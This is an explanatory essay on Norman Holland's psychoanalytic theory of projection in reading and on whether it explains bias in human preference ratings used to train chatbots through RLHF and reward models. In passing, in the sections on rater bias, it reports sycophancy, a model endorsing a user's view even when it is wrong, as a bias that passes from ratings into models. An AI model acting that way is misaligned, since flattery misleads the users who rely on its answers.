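# Norman Holland's theory of projection in reading, and whether it explains bias in human ratings of AI outputs

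## How human ratings train AI models, and the argument about projection

Norman Holland (1927–2017) was an American psychoanalytic critic who argued that readers remake a text to fit their own personality, partly by projecting onto it, so two people who disagree about a story may each be finding something of themselves in it. Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare a model's responses and pick the better one, then train the model to produce more of what those people picked. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If Holland was right, these raters may project care, contempt or honesty onto a response, and their choices may pass those qualities on to the model.

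Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help plan a loan against the family house so they can put the money into a single cryptocurrency. The model produces two responses, and both decline. One says only, "I won't help with this. You could lose your home." The other sympathizes with the user's money worries, explains the danger at more length, and then offers to look at other options.

The short reply's ten words mention neither contempt nor respect, but one rater (a person paid or asked to judge AI responses) finds contempt in them, as if the user weren't worth another sentence. A second rater finds respect, because the reply treats the user as an adult who can take a plain no. The first rater picks the warm reply, and the second picks the short one.

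### From one choice to a trained model

The developer keeps this episode as a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two responses, and the rater's choice, but mostly not the rater's reasons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that collect more detail, such as an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal before training on it. A rater who saw contempt in the curt reply and a rater who simply likes longer answers therefore produce the same data.

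The comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score predicting what raters would prefer. Scores and choices connect through the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians had been using for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the warm refusal at 1.5 and the curt one at 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose the warm reply. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters.

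Training runs this calculation in reverse, working from raters' choices to scores. The developer adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If the warm reply scores 1 point higher than the curt one, each choice of the warm reply adds about 0.31 to the total and each choice of the curt one adds about 1.31, because the model gave the curt reply a lower probability of being chosen. If 73 raters in 100 pick the warm reply, the total for this pair is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1. If the raters split evenly, it is lowest when the gap is zero, so the pair doesn't train the reward model to score warmth higher.

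A reward model learns from many different pairs, so it picks up whatever tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and "the annotator's psychology, culture, and the interface they used" among the things a reward model compresses into one number.

The last stage trains the chatbot itself. The developer takes a batch of prompts, has the current model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and updates the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Raters do not read these new responses; the reward model stands in for them. Since a model that chased the score without limit could drift into strange text that happens to score well, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full objective is to maximise

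E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have come apart, and β sets how much that distance costs. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, credits OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 with making this recipe canonical: fine-tune on example answers, fit a reward model, then optimise against it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot straight to the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry logic, so a slant in the comparisons can reach the chatbot by that route as well.

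### Who the raters are and what instructions they get

Most raters for the best-known models are professionals working through intermediaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company uses data work platforms to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Ordinary users also supply some ratings when a chatbot asks them which of two answers is better, though developers might use those ratings only to evaluate models.

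In the commercial process Lambert describes, a developer signs a contract with a vendor and the two agree on instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract of about $500,000. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, which serve partly to calibrate the raters. In an early Anthropic interface, the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies. This matters for projection because the curt refusal is then addressed to the rater.

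Lambert describes raters' instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, but Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, say that developers typically ask "which output is better" with limited guidance. Both accounts can be true, because a long document can specify whether the model should help someone bet their house without specifying which of two sound refusals is better.

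Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion. In their example, a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. One possible reply lists frightening diagnoses and sends the user straight to a doctor, another recommends a doctor in soothing terms, and a third tells the user to relax and sleep. Raters who want accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance, but rank them differently, will prefer different replies. Similarly, a rater who values bluntness over comfort could choose the curt refusal over the other one without imagining any attitude behind it.

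Carelessness is another ordinary explanation for a split. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who either considers a comparison carefully and answers as a random member of the population would, or flips a coin. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. They also note that a preference usually has no true label, so a buyer cannot catch a bad rater simply by checking the answers against a key. Their model does not treat projection separately, so someone who studies the curt refusal closely and finds contempt in it counts as a careful rater.

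It is also hard to find out how often raters disagree. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most of their methods sections give no statistics on agreement between raters.

### How much still rests on human preferences in 2026

Human ratings play a smaller part in training AI models than they did in 2022, though nobody outside the laboratories can give a figure. Lambert, speaking in March 2026, described a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. In that account, human preferences "haven't gone away", but they change more slowly and get less of the industry's attention.

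Other AI models now also do much of the comparing, in large part because they are cheaper. In the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one by a leading model costs less than a cent. Academic work finds that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback. Frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown.

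Verifiable rewards don't help with the example of the two refusals, because no program can check whether a refusal is contemptuous. So the question about projection mainly concerns tone, advice, emotional support and other open-ended writing. For tasks like these, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an AI judge assesses a response on each one and combines the results into a reward. Using an AI judge to make the preference comparisons may not remove the problem, since the judge has usually been through preference training itself and could have picked up its raters' habits.

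### The argument in four premises

Put as strictly as possible, the case that Holland's theory explains bias in AI training runs as follows.

1. Readers remake texts in terms of their own identity, partly by projecting onto them.
2. Rating an AI response is reading of this kind.
3. What raters project includes intentions, such as contempt or care, and these move their choices.
4. The effect does not cancel across raters, so the reward model learns it.

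Premise 1 is Holland's own and has to be judged by evidence about readers. Premises 2 and 3 together can be called the transfer claim, which is that raters read AI responses as Holland says people read literature, and that this changes what they choose. Premise 4 is the bias claim. The conclusion needs all four premises, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

An obvious reason to doubt premise 2 is that a rater has instructions, a quota and a choice to make, unlike someone with time to read a story. However, *The question of AI authorship* (2026) draws on literary theorists such as Umberto Eco to argue that machine-generated writing "compels the reader to supply interpretive coherence", because there is no author's intention to recover. If so, readers might project more of themselves onto AI text than onto a novel. But the paper is about how people might learn to read AI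 writing and doesn't discuss raters, and a ten-word refusal leaves much less to interpret than a story.

Premise 3 does not distinguish projection from the use of a shared convention. A rater may attribute an intention to the curt reply because curtness between people often signals contempt, a convention the rater shares with nearly everyone. Projection in Holland's sense would mean that the contempt came from something particular to that rater, and a single choice cannot show which explanation is correct.

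People may also just like the warm wording. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested rewrites that made a reply more receptive, meaning that it engaged openly with what the asker had said. Even participants who judged the asker to be in the wrong preferred the rewrites. Their estimated preference on one measure was 1.17 when a person had written the original reply and 0.28 when a model had. This taste is widely shared and does not depend on taking the asker's side. It could explain the first rater's choice without reference to that rater's personality, but it does not explain the second rater's choice.

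Premise 4 looks like the hardest to defend, partly because it is in tension with premise 1. If each reader projects something personal, as Holland holds, we would expect raters to project in different directions. Some would see contempt where others see respect, and the fitted gap between the two refusals would shrink towards zero. The reward model learns a bias only if many raters lean the same way. Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is the reverse, would favour the view that personal readings mostly cancel out. But elsewhere in the same book, Lambert lists several biases that pass from human comparisons into models, including sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong.

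Another difficulty is that "bias" implies a standard that the ratings miss. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters' judgments might play: extending the designers' own judgments, providing evidence about some moral or social fact, or having authority in their own right over what the model should do. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgments, and the designers see nothing wrong with a brief refusal, then finding contempt in it is a mistake. Raters who serve as evidence are also mistaken if there is a fact about whether the reply is contemptuous and they get it wrong. If raters have authority, it is less clear that anything has gone wrong. Users may well see contempt in the same ten words, and a developer might reasonably want a model that avoids giving that impression.

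No published study appears to have applied Holland's theory to people who rate AI responses, so the four premises are a reconstruction that nobody has tested as a set. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, does suggest that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse responses that match their own beliefs and worldviews, and that this may be one source of sycophancy in reward models. Egocentric bias is a concept from social psychology and involves no psychoanalytic defence.

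Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the argument closest in form in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation, and that this shift survives averaging and enters the reward model. They present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and an audit plan, and say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They mention projection only as a rival explanation, in which users may attribute emotional qualities to a model however it actually behaves. Still, their account addresses the problem with premise 4. Raters at one vendor often work to the same schedule on the same distressing material, which could bias them in the same direction, whereas Holland's theory of individual identity does not explain why raters would share a bias.

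## Holland's account of how readers remake a text

In *The Dynamics of Literary Response* (1968), Holland's first theory of reading treated a literary work as a fixed thing that draws fairly fixed responses from its readers, which would lead us to expect raters to agree. He came to believe that readers remake a text only after he interviewed students about short stories and their answers didn't fit the theory. His 1985 version gives more weight to what readers have in common. Projection plays a different part in each version, so anyone applying Holland to raters has to say which one they mean.

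### The fantasy in the text

Holland began as a New Critic, one of a school of critics who studied how the parts of a poem or story fit together into a whole. Holland (1999) describes the method in *The Story of a Psychoanalytic Critic*. The critic groups the details of a play into themes, such as the images of disease in *Hamlet*, then groups those into larger themes until one central theme covers everything. Holland was very good at this, and used to offer a bottle of Scotch to any of his Shakespeare students who could pick five consecutive words from a play that he couldn't relate to its central theme.

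Between 1959 and 1966 he also trained at the Boston Psychoanalytic Institute, and he used two ideas from that training in *Dynamics*. One was that wishes and fears from early childhood, such as those about being fed or controlled, continue into adult life as fantasies. The other was the defence, a way of coping with something painful or frightening, such as repressing it, denying it, or turning anger into exaggerated kindness. Holland argued that literary works contain layers of childhood fantasies, and that literary form handles them much as defences do. An author who splits one character into two, or leaves an event out, keeps the fantasy under control and moves it towards an acceptable meaning. Holland wrote that "a literary work dreams a dream for us," a line quoted in *Psychoanalytic Literary Criticism* (Grujicic-Alatriste, 2013).

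On this view, a reader takes in a process that is already complete in the text. Mailloux (1982), whose *Interpretive Conventions* compares several theories of reading, notes that this makes similar responses easy to explain, since different readers can take in the same text. They can still disagree about the moral of a story or how good it is. But readers mostly take material in from the text, which psychoanalysts call introjection, rather than putting their own material into it, which is projection.

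### Five readers and one story

*5 Readers Reading* (1975) describes how Holland tried the theory on five literature students, paid volunteers whom he called Sam, Saul, Shep, Sebastian and Sandra. They all read the same stories. The main one was William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily", and two others were by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway. The students took personality tests, and Holland interviewed them, asking set questions and inviting them to free-associate, or say whatever came to mind.

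Holland expected each reader to take in some of the story and filter out the rest. By his analysis, "A Rose for Emily" contained images from what psychoanalysts call the anal stage of childhood, with its struggles over control, so those images should have appeared in the students' responses, coloured by each student's own preoccupations. In extracts from the book published in French as *Psychanalyse et lecture (extraits de 5 Readers Reading)*, Holland (1978) admits that the responses were far too idiosyncratic to be explained by filtering alone. So he reluctantly tried the opposite explanation and asked what each reader had added.

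The book begins with one image from Faulkner. The townspeople remember Emily Grierson and her father as a sort of painting. Emily is a slender figure in white at the back, and her father stands in silhouette in front, with his back to her and a horsewhip in his hand. The open front door frames them both. Although the description is very exact and the five students had similar training, they read it in five dramatically different ways. Holland set out to find what in each student's character made the difference.

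In the same story, Faulkner writes that Colonel Sartoris "fathered the edict" that no Black woshould appear on the streets without an apron. In *Unity Identity Text Self*, Holland (1975) compares how three students from the five-reader study responded to "fathered". Sandra enjoyed the irony of using such grand language for petty bigotry. Saul thought the word meant practically the same as "supported", though he supposed one could bring in paternalism. Sebastian found the phrase strange, because it made him think of fathering a child, and he took it as a hint of sex between the town's white and Black residents. Since all three read the same word, Holland argues that the text alone can't explain why it was heroic to one, neutral to another and sexual to the third, and that the variation comes from the readers.

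Holland tied such differences to personality. He says Saul and Sebastian had learned to deal with the world in terms of authority, and so had to see a thing as authority before they could deal with it. Sam and Sandra saw the world as sources of strength, because that matched their fears and hopes. The comments on "fathered" fit these descriptions, perhaps too easily. Sandra picks out the powerful language and enjoys it, while Saul and Sebastian both deal with a lawgiver, whom Saul makes bland and Sebastian makes sexual. But the two men share the concern with authority and still read the word quite differently, so knowing about that concern would not have let anyone predict what either would say. Holland's full portraits are much more detailed, but he built them from everything the students said, including their comments on the stories.

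Holland agreed that age, sex, nationality, class and reading experience would all make some difference. But people who match on all of these can still disagree completely about a text, and people with little in common sometimes agree, so he thought something more individual had to be involved.

### The identity theme

Holland took the term "identity theme" from the work of Heinz Lichtenstein, a psychoanalyst he met after moving to Buffalo in 1966. An identity theme is the constant pattern that an observer finds in everything a person does, and especially in what they say. Lichtenstein compared it to a melody. A musician can play endless variations on a melody, and a listener can work back from the variations to the melody itself. In an outline called *Norman N. Holland's Thinking*, Holland defines a person's identity as an identity theme "plus the history of variations acted out on that theme".

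Lichtenstein traced the theme to infancy. A newborn could adapt to the world in many ways, and the mother's unconscious needs bring out one of them, so that the baby becomes the child of this particular mother. After that the theme is irreversible, though the person can keep varying it for life. Before her analysis, Lichtenstein's patient Anna S. dreamed of a mad lover who would feed on her blood until she had no separate identity left. After treatment she still felt so much a part of her lover that his arms were her arms. Holland takes both as variations on one need, to be the essence of somebody else. The treatment had improved her life without changing the theme. He thought brainwashing, severe trauma and psychosis could likewise change a person's politics or openness radically but not the theme.

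That is a very strong claim, but Holland's account of reading doesn't need all of it. In *Unity Identity Text Self*, he says he can assume that an adult has a constant theme, whether or not it goes back to the mother. His example is the poet Robert Frost, whose theme he describes as managing huge, unmanageable unknowns through small, familiar things. Frost loved *Robinson Crusoe* because it shows how the limited can make itself snug in the limitless. He called himself a "synecdochist", after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. He also told people that Einstein's theory was wonderful but no better than a metaphor you or I might come up with before five o'clock. Holland sees the same theme in all these remarks about novels, poetry and physics.

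Holland looked for a person's identity theme with the same method he had used to interpret Shakespeare's plays. He wrote that unity is to a text as identity is to a self. An identity theme is therefore an interpretation, and another interpreter might find a different one. Holland accepted this, writing in an essay on human identity that any theme he finds in you depends on "my identity as well as yours". He also allowed that one theme might describe several people, as one literary theme can describe several books.

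### What the reader does, step by step

Holland sums up a reader's activity in the acronym DEFT, which stands for defence, expectation, fantasy and transformation. Near the end of *5 Readers Reading*, he states a principle for each. He presents the four in sequence but regards them as aspects of a single act.

Expectation concerns what the reader wants from the work. Holland says that when readers respond well to part of a story, they see that part as acting out what they were hoping for, and its events give them inner solutions and satisfactions.

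For this to happen, readers must be able to build, from the words in front of them, at least part of their defences, meaning their usual ways of coping with what they fear and want. Holland compares this to a tunnel that only objects of a certain shape can pass through. The work must match at least some part of the reader's defences exactly, and the reader may break it up, change its tone or remodel it considerably to get that match. Without the match, the reader blocks the experience.

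*Unity Identity Text Self* illustrates the point with hypothetical readers of *Hamlet* for whom authority figures are both the great danger and the great attraction. One reader, who usually copes by setting up alternatives to what authority demands, may respond above all to the play's double plots and paired characters. Another, who copes by putting limits on authority, may enjoy the irony and farce around Polonius and the gravediggers. A third, who copes by complying, may accept the author's authority without much criticism. These readers share a fear but find different things in the play because they defend themselves against that fear in different ways.

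Once readers' defences have let some of the work in, readers project into it the pleasures that matter most to them. Holland's phrase for this is "fantasy projects fantasy". In 1968 he had located the fantasy in the text. He now says that the story has no fantasies of its own and serves as a "promptuary", an old word for a storehouse, from which readers take language to build theirs. At this stage the story need only loosely match a reader's fantasies. Readers can freely use anything their defences have admitted, and Holland thinks this explains how one man can enjoy both *Death in Venice* and Hemingway, even though their fantasies seem to have little in common.

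The remaining step is transformation. Raw fantasy tends to bring guilt and anxiety, so the reader turns it into something coherent and respectable, such as a moral, a social point or an admiration for how the story fits together. The result is the conscious interpretation, which the reader can describe to an interviewer. If the transformation fails, the reader feels uneasy. Holland suggests remembering the sequence by picturing a square-root sign. The short stroke at the left is the narrow filter of the defences, the low point is the unconscious fantasy, and the long rise to the right is the move towards meaning.

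Holland's overarching principle is that identity re-creates itself. Readers use the work to make another variation on their own theme. In his autobiographical essay, he describes how his view changed from 1968: "it was the reader who did the transforming, not the text".

Even in 1975, Holland thought a text limited what readers could find in it. The words on the page are there for everyone, and a reader who ignored them completely would have an experience nobody else could share, which Holland considered rare. He judged interpretations by how well they brought a text's details together and whether other people could use them to make sense of their own experience of it. But he said the limits a text places on its readers "do not coerce anyone". Mailloux finds this part of the theory unclear because Holland keeps mentioning "raw materials" in the text without explaining how they can exist before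 a reader has interpreted them.

Holland also suggested briefly that groups might work the same way. A corporation, tribe or nation could have an identity theme, visible in its past choices, and could shape events to fit its own defences and fantasies. Each member would then use the group's shared experience as raw material for a private one. This could give raters at the same vendor similar biases. But Holland proposed it only as a possible extension of his theory, and his interviews with five students about short stories do not test it.

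### Identity and feedback

The 1985 version comes from *The I*, which Holland liked to think of as his magnum opus (Pagan, 2018). By then he was reading more cognitive psychology and had come to think of perception as feedback. In *The Critical I*, Holland (1992) explains the idea with a car's cruise control. The device compares the car's actual speed with the speed the driver has set. If the driver sets it to 65, it feeds the engine more fuel when the car is doing 60 and less when it is doing 68. People perceive in a similar way, he argues. We try out a guess on the world and get back either a reward or chaos, nothing, or a painful correction. In Holland's model, a person's identity plays the driver's part by setting what the person is looking for and what will satisfy them.

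In Holland's summary of *The I* there are four levels of these loops:

| Level | Who shares it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Humans in general | The workings of the senses |
| Codes | Everyone in a culture | A red light means stop |
| Canons | Groups within a culture | Marxist or psychoanalytic ways of interpreting |
| Individual | Nobody else | A person's own identity theme |

*The Critical I* updates the model with a small study of film viewers that shows how the levels fit together. Kimberley McSherry, a graduate student at Buffalo, took Agnes, Ted and Holland himself (called "Norm" in the book) to see *The Story of O*, a soft-porn film about a woman, O, who submits to whippings and other abuse to prove her love. McSherry expected the men and the woman to react differently, and Holland thought that if any film could determine how viewers responded, a pornographic one would. McSherry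 found no such pattern.

All three agreed about what was on the screen and could follow a flashback, but they differed over what it meant. The film plays its opening scene twice, in two versions. Agnes, who often revised her own daydreams, decided that the film was somebody's fantasy and relaxed, since she wouldn't have to do anything about it. Norm took the repetition as a sign that the film was a fable and started looking for the moral. Ted had been afraid of seeing victims, and he could enjoy the film once he had decided that O consented to what happened to her. Agnes thought that O had no free will left once she had entered the castle. Twice, while talking about people who control or submit, Ted broke off to complain about the interviewer's microphone.

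Holland thinks each of them was dealing with a fear of being controlled. Agnes thought control depended on the place you are in, Norm on knowing the rules, and Ted on whether you can refuse. This is an appealing reading of the transcripts, and the microphone incident is memorable, but it is based on three people from one graduate programme, and Holland was one of them.

The feedback model gives Holland a better explanation of agreement than he had in 1975. The convention that curtness signals contempt would be a code, which raters would share whatever their personalities. A vendor's instructions might work as a canon for the raters who have learned them. Identity would explain the remaining differences, such as why one rater hears respect in the curt refusal. So the model can accommodate a bias that many raters share, but it attributes most of that bias to codes and canons, which Holland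 can explain without projection.

### How much of the theory is projection

Holland objected when other critics reduced his theory to projection. In a 1985 article in *PMLA*, Marshall Alcorn and Mark Bracher wrote that he tended "to understand all identification as projective identification". They meant that, in Holland's account, readers put their own fantasies and defences into a text and never take in anything foreign from it. In a reply printed with theirs under the title *Literature, Psychoanalysis, and Reader Response*, Holland called this "not quite accurate". He conceded that before 1976 he "may have overemphasized" how far readers edit texts to suit themselves, a claim that critics at the time had thought farfetched. But he said he had also been trying to explain how we perceive anything, "the alien as well as the congenial", and he offered the feedback model as the way to do it.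 He added that this model is no more solipsistic than most modern theories of perception, in which the perceiver's mind also dominates what comes in through the senses.

The earlier book partly supports him. *5 Readers Reading* compares a person to an amoeba, which takes in only the food it can use. Each piece slightly changes the amoeba's chemistry, and so changes how it takes in the next. But Holland also says there that new experiences change our character on a small scale, while our character changes new experiences on a large scale in order to stay the same. Alcorn and Bracher were therefore wrong about "all", but right that the theory gives more weight to character's effect on experience.

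Within DEFT, the word "projects" belongs to fantasy. Readers project the kind of pleasure they characteristically look for, which need not be anything they are ashamed of. Psychoanalysts also use "projection" for one particular defence, in which people see in others what they can't accept in themselves. In the abstract of a 1973 essay collected in *Norman Holland's articles online*, Holland sorts the many defences into four kinds of displacement and classes projection as a displacement in direction. A reader might rely on that defence or on some other. Holland describes Saul's habit of meeting the world as authority as a way of shaping what he perceives until it fits his defences, though it looks like projection in the everyday sense.

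Defences matter more than the projected fantasy in predicting what someone will like. Holland makes a reader's response depend on whether the text matches their defences. Grujicic-Alatriste, who used DEFT to teach short stories to two Japanese learners of English, also connects defence with whether a reader likes or dislikes a text. Readers project a fantasy only after their defences have admitted something from the text. Taken strictly, this means that a rater who recoils from the curt refusal has not projected a fantasy onto it, because their defences did not admit it. The contempt would have to come from how the rater defends against being refused, or from what they expected a refusal to be like.

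Even when identity shapes what a person sees, it may not determine their verdict. Holland once compared his review of Fellini's film *8½* with his response to it thirty-two years later. Both times he saw the film as a contrast between maleness and femaleness, but he objected to it the first time and liked it the second. He concluded that "our perceptual style does not change over the years", although our values do. This is only one man's report on himself, but if he was right, two raters could see the same attitude in a response and still choose differently.

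## Four things called projection, and what each predicts about ratings

A rater who marks down a chatbot's refusal because it is "judging me" may be projecting, but the word covers four different processes. Freud used it for defensive projection, in which people see in others an unwanted trait or wish that they deny in themselves. In Holland's theory, readers project onto a text the kind of pleasure they characteristically look for. Social psychologists usually mean social projection, in which people assume that others share their thoughts, feelings or desires, with no defence involved. People also use the word loosely when someone treats a text or act as the product of an aim or attitude, rightly or wrongly, which is better called intention attribution.

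Anyone who believes a reply is judging them is attributing an intention to it, whatever caused the belief. Defence, fantasy and social projection are possible causes, and we would expect each to produce the belief in different people.

Suppose the warmer of the two refusals to help someone borrow against the family house reads, "I can hear how worried you are about money. I'm not comfortable helping you borrow against your home for this, because you could lose it. Would you like to look at some other options?" Ten raters, who each typed the request themselves, see this reply. Four of them comment "It's judging me" and mark it down.

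### When nobody is projecting

Some of the four raters may dislike the style rather than feel judged. A rater who is irritated by sympathy from software, or by replies that end in a question, might express that irritation as "judging me." That rater should also mark down a recipe written in the same style, even though a recipe contains nothing about the rater to judge.

Or the raters may have understood the reply correctly. If it had said that a responsible parent wouldn't risk the family home, we wouldn't need a theory of projection to explain the complaint. The actual wording, "I'm not comfortable", is less clear, but people do use it as a polite way to express moral disapproval, so a rater who hears disapproval in it is relying on a convention that many users share. The rater could be right about how the sentence comes across even if no disapproval lay behind it.

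Projection explains the complaint only if the raters read more judgment into the reply than its wording supports, and do so because of something about themselves.

### Projection as a defence

If the four raters are projecting in Freud's sense, they would hate to think of themselves as judgmental. They condemn others, deny it, and see the condemnation in the reply instead. Clinicians have long suspected that this happens, but according to a research summary on Grantome, a grant database, there is "very little compelling empirical evidence" for it.

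The summary also describes a model that Newman, Duff and Baumeister published in 1997. Some people suspect that they are less nice, intelligent or honest than they would like to be, and try not to think about it. But suppressing a thought tends to make it come to mind more easily. When these people then meet somebody whose behaviour is open to interpretation, the suppressed trait is the first explanation that occurs to them. Govorun, Fuegen and Payne (2006) point out that projection in this model is a side effect of trying and failing not to think about something, whereas in Freud's account the unconscious expels the trait to deceive the ego.

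In *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003), Schimel, Greenberg and Martens told some participants that they had a lot of repressed anger and others that they had little. They then had only some of each group rate how angry an ambiguous person was. Among these raters, those told they had a lot of repressed anger saw more anger in the person. Everyone also completed partial words, a standard test of whether a subject is on someone's mind. Anger was least on the minds of participants who had been told they had a lot of repressed anger and had then rated the other person.

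The word-completion result is the stronger evidence of a defence. Worrying about anger could make people quicker to notice it without any defence, but that wouldn't explain why anger was less on their minds once they had seen it in someone else. A second experiment, with a different trait, had the same basic results.

These experiments tested only whether people who fear that they have a trait see that same trait in others. The participants didn't need a lifelong problem with anger, because the experimenters gave them the worry on the spot. By analogy, a rater whose vendor had just criticised them for harsh scoring would be a good candidate to find the refusal judgmental. The experiments didn't test whether a rater who is ashamed of their own debts would do the same, though a clinician could say that this person hears their own reproach in the reply.

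Raters who project defensively wouldn't know they were doing it. Wegner and Smart (1997), in *Deep Cognitive Activation*, describe thoughts that are accessible enough to affect a person's judgment even though the person can't report them. If asked for a reason, these raters would sincerely point to the wording. They should also find other ambiguous texts judgmental, including texts addressed to somebody else. The effect might not last all day, though. If seeing anger in another person brings relief, calling one refusal judgmental could make the rater less likely to call the next one judgmental.

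### What Holland's readers project

In the abstract of his 1975 essay on identity, Holland says readers shape a text to match their "characteristic defenses, fantasies, and coherences". This kind of projection doesn't require readers to deny a trait of their own or to have an opinion about what the author meant.

So anyone who says that raters project *intentions* is adding to Holland's theory. They have to show that a rater's fantasy or fear turns into a belief about the attitude behind the reply, and that this belief affects the rater's choice.

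Holland's case material offers some support for the first step. Readers like Saul and Sebastian, who were concerned about authority, might take a refusal as an authority telling them no, and could easily feel judged as a result. But Holland's theory can also explain the low rating without the belief. *Psychological Reader‑response Theory* (2016), an introduction to this school of criticism, uses the example of Pecola, the abused girl in Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye*. A reader may find Pecola threatening because she brings back their own experience of being a victim. One such reader might then interpret her as a case of self-destructive weakness, and another as a case of spiritual innocence. Neither interpretation depends on what Morrison thinks of her readers, because both come from the readers' own unconscious conflicts, though the readers don't realise it.

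A rater could recoil from the refusal in the same way. For example, it might stir up an old fear of being controlled, and the rater's usual defences might fail to turn it into something tolerable. The rater would then settle on "It's judging me" afterwards as a presentable reason for disliking the reply. The intention the rater attributes to the AI would be part of that explanation and wouldn't have caused the dislike.

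Holland came closer to chatbots in *The Internet Regression*, a 1996 essay on behaviour online. He argued that computers encourage fantasies of immense power, and also fears of damage and dependence. In his account, the computer is the ideal helpmate because it does what you tell it, waits patiently, and "does not criticize or judge you". A machine that refuses a request spoils that fantasy, and perhaps the people most attached to the fantasy would feel the refusal as criticism. This is an extrapolation, since the essay is about email and chat rooms. Holland was more concerned with people treating each other as machines than with people treating machines as human. He thought people online attacked each other because they treated the person at the other end as a machine that couldn't be hurt.

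Holland never ran an experiment that assigned readers to different conditions, so there is no effect size to compare with those from the psychologists' experiments. His theory does imply that being judged, or controlled, should matter in the four raters' lives well beyond this task, as part of what Holland called an identity theme. They could defend their interpretation of the reply but couldn't trace it to that theme. The same concern should appear in their responses to other texts for years, though in varying forms. A rater who feels judged by this refusal might admire a much sterner one if its sternness suits their defences.

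That last allowance makes the theory hard to test on ratings, because almost any pattern of choices will fit if a complaint and a compliment can both count as variations on one theme. Holland would also expect four people to make the same comment for four different reasons. In a long interview, one might turn out to mind the refusal itself and another the pity in "I can hear how worried you are".

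### Assuming that others are like oneself

Social projection has much better experimental support. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket had filmed the reader praising it and wanted permission to use the film in a commercial. Students who would sign the release guessed that 76% of their peers would too, while those who wouldn't guessed 57%. Both groups expected most people to sign, so the effect is relative. People who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do.

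The researchers then tested a real choice by asking 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% would agree, and those who refused estimated 33%. In fact 60% agreed, so the refusers' estimate was much less accurate. The students asked to wear the "Repent" sign split evenly. Both groups expected most people to choose as they had, with those who agreed predicting that 64% would agree and those who refused predicting that 77% would refuse.

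Another result from this experiment is more relevant to the refusal. The students also judged the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused. On an index that combined eight traits, students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the wearer (140) than about the other refuser (107). Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about the wearer (120) and the refuser (125). Ross and colleagues think people see their own choice as a normal response to the situation, and a different choice as a sign of the other person's personality.

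If this carries over to AI responses, the raters who complain should be those who would have helped with the loan. The refusal doesn't seem like the obvious answer to them, so they look for an attitude behind it. A rater who would also have refused sees only ordinary caution. Others among the four might complain because they would say "I'm not comfortable" only if they disapproved of someone, and they assume the reply means the same thing.

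The basic finding about consensus has held up well. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes it as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and says it persists even after people learn the true figures. Krueger and Clement (1994) set out the usual case that it is irrational. Part of that case is that your own response is a sample of one, so it should count for little when you have information about other people. But a rater often has no such information. Someone who felt judged, and knows nothing about how other users would feel, isn't foolish to guess that many would too.

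People seem to project even more when they can't check their guess. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, quoted in *The faces of God in America* (2018), thought that if horses could draw, their gods would look like horses. Epley, Converse and colleagues tested a modern version of this idea in seven studies, reported in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs* (2009). They asked believers for their own views, God's views and other people's. The issues included abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq war, according to Mockingbird's *i like it so god would like it too* (2010). Believers' own views matched those they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people.

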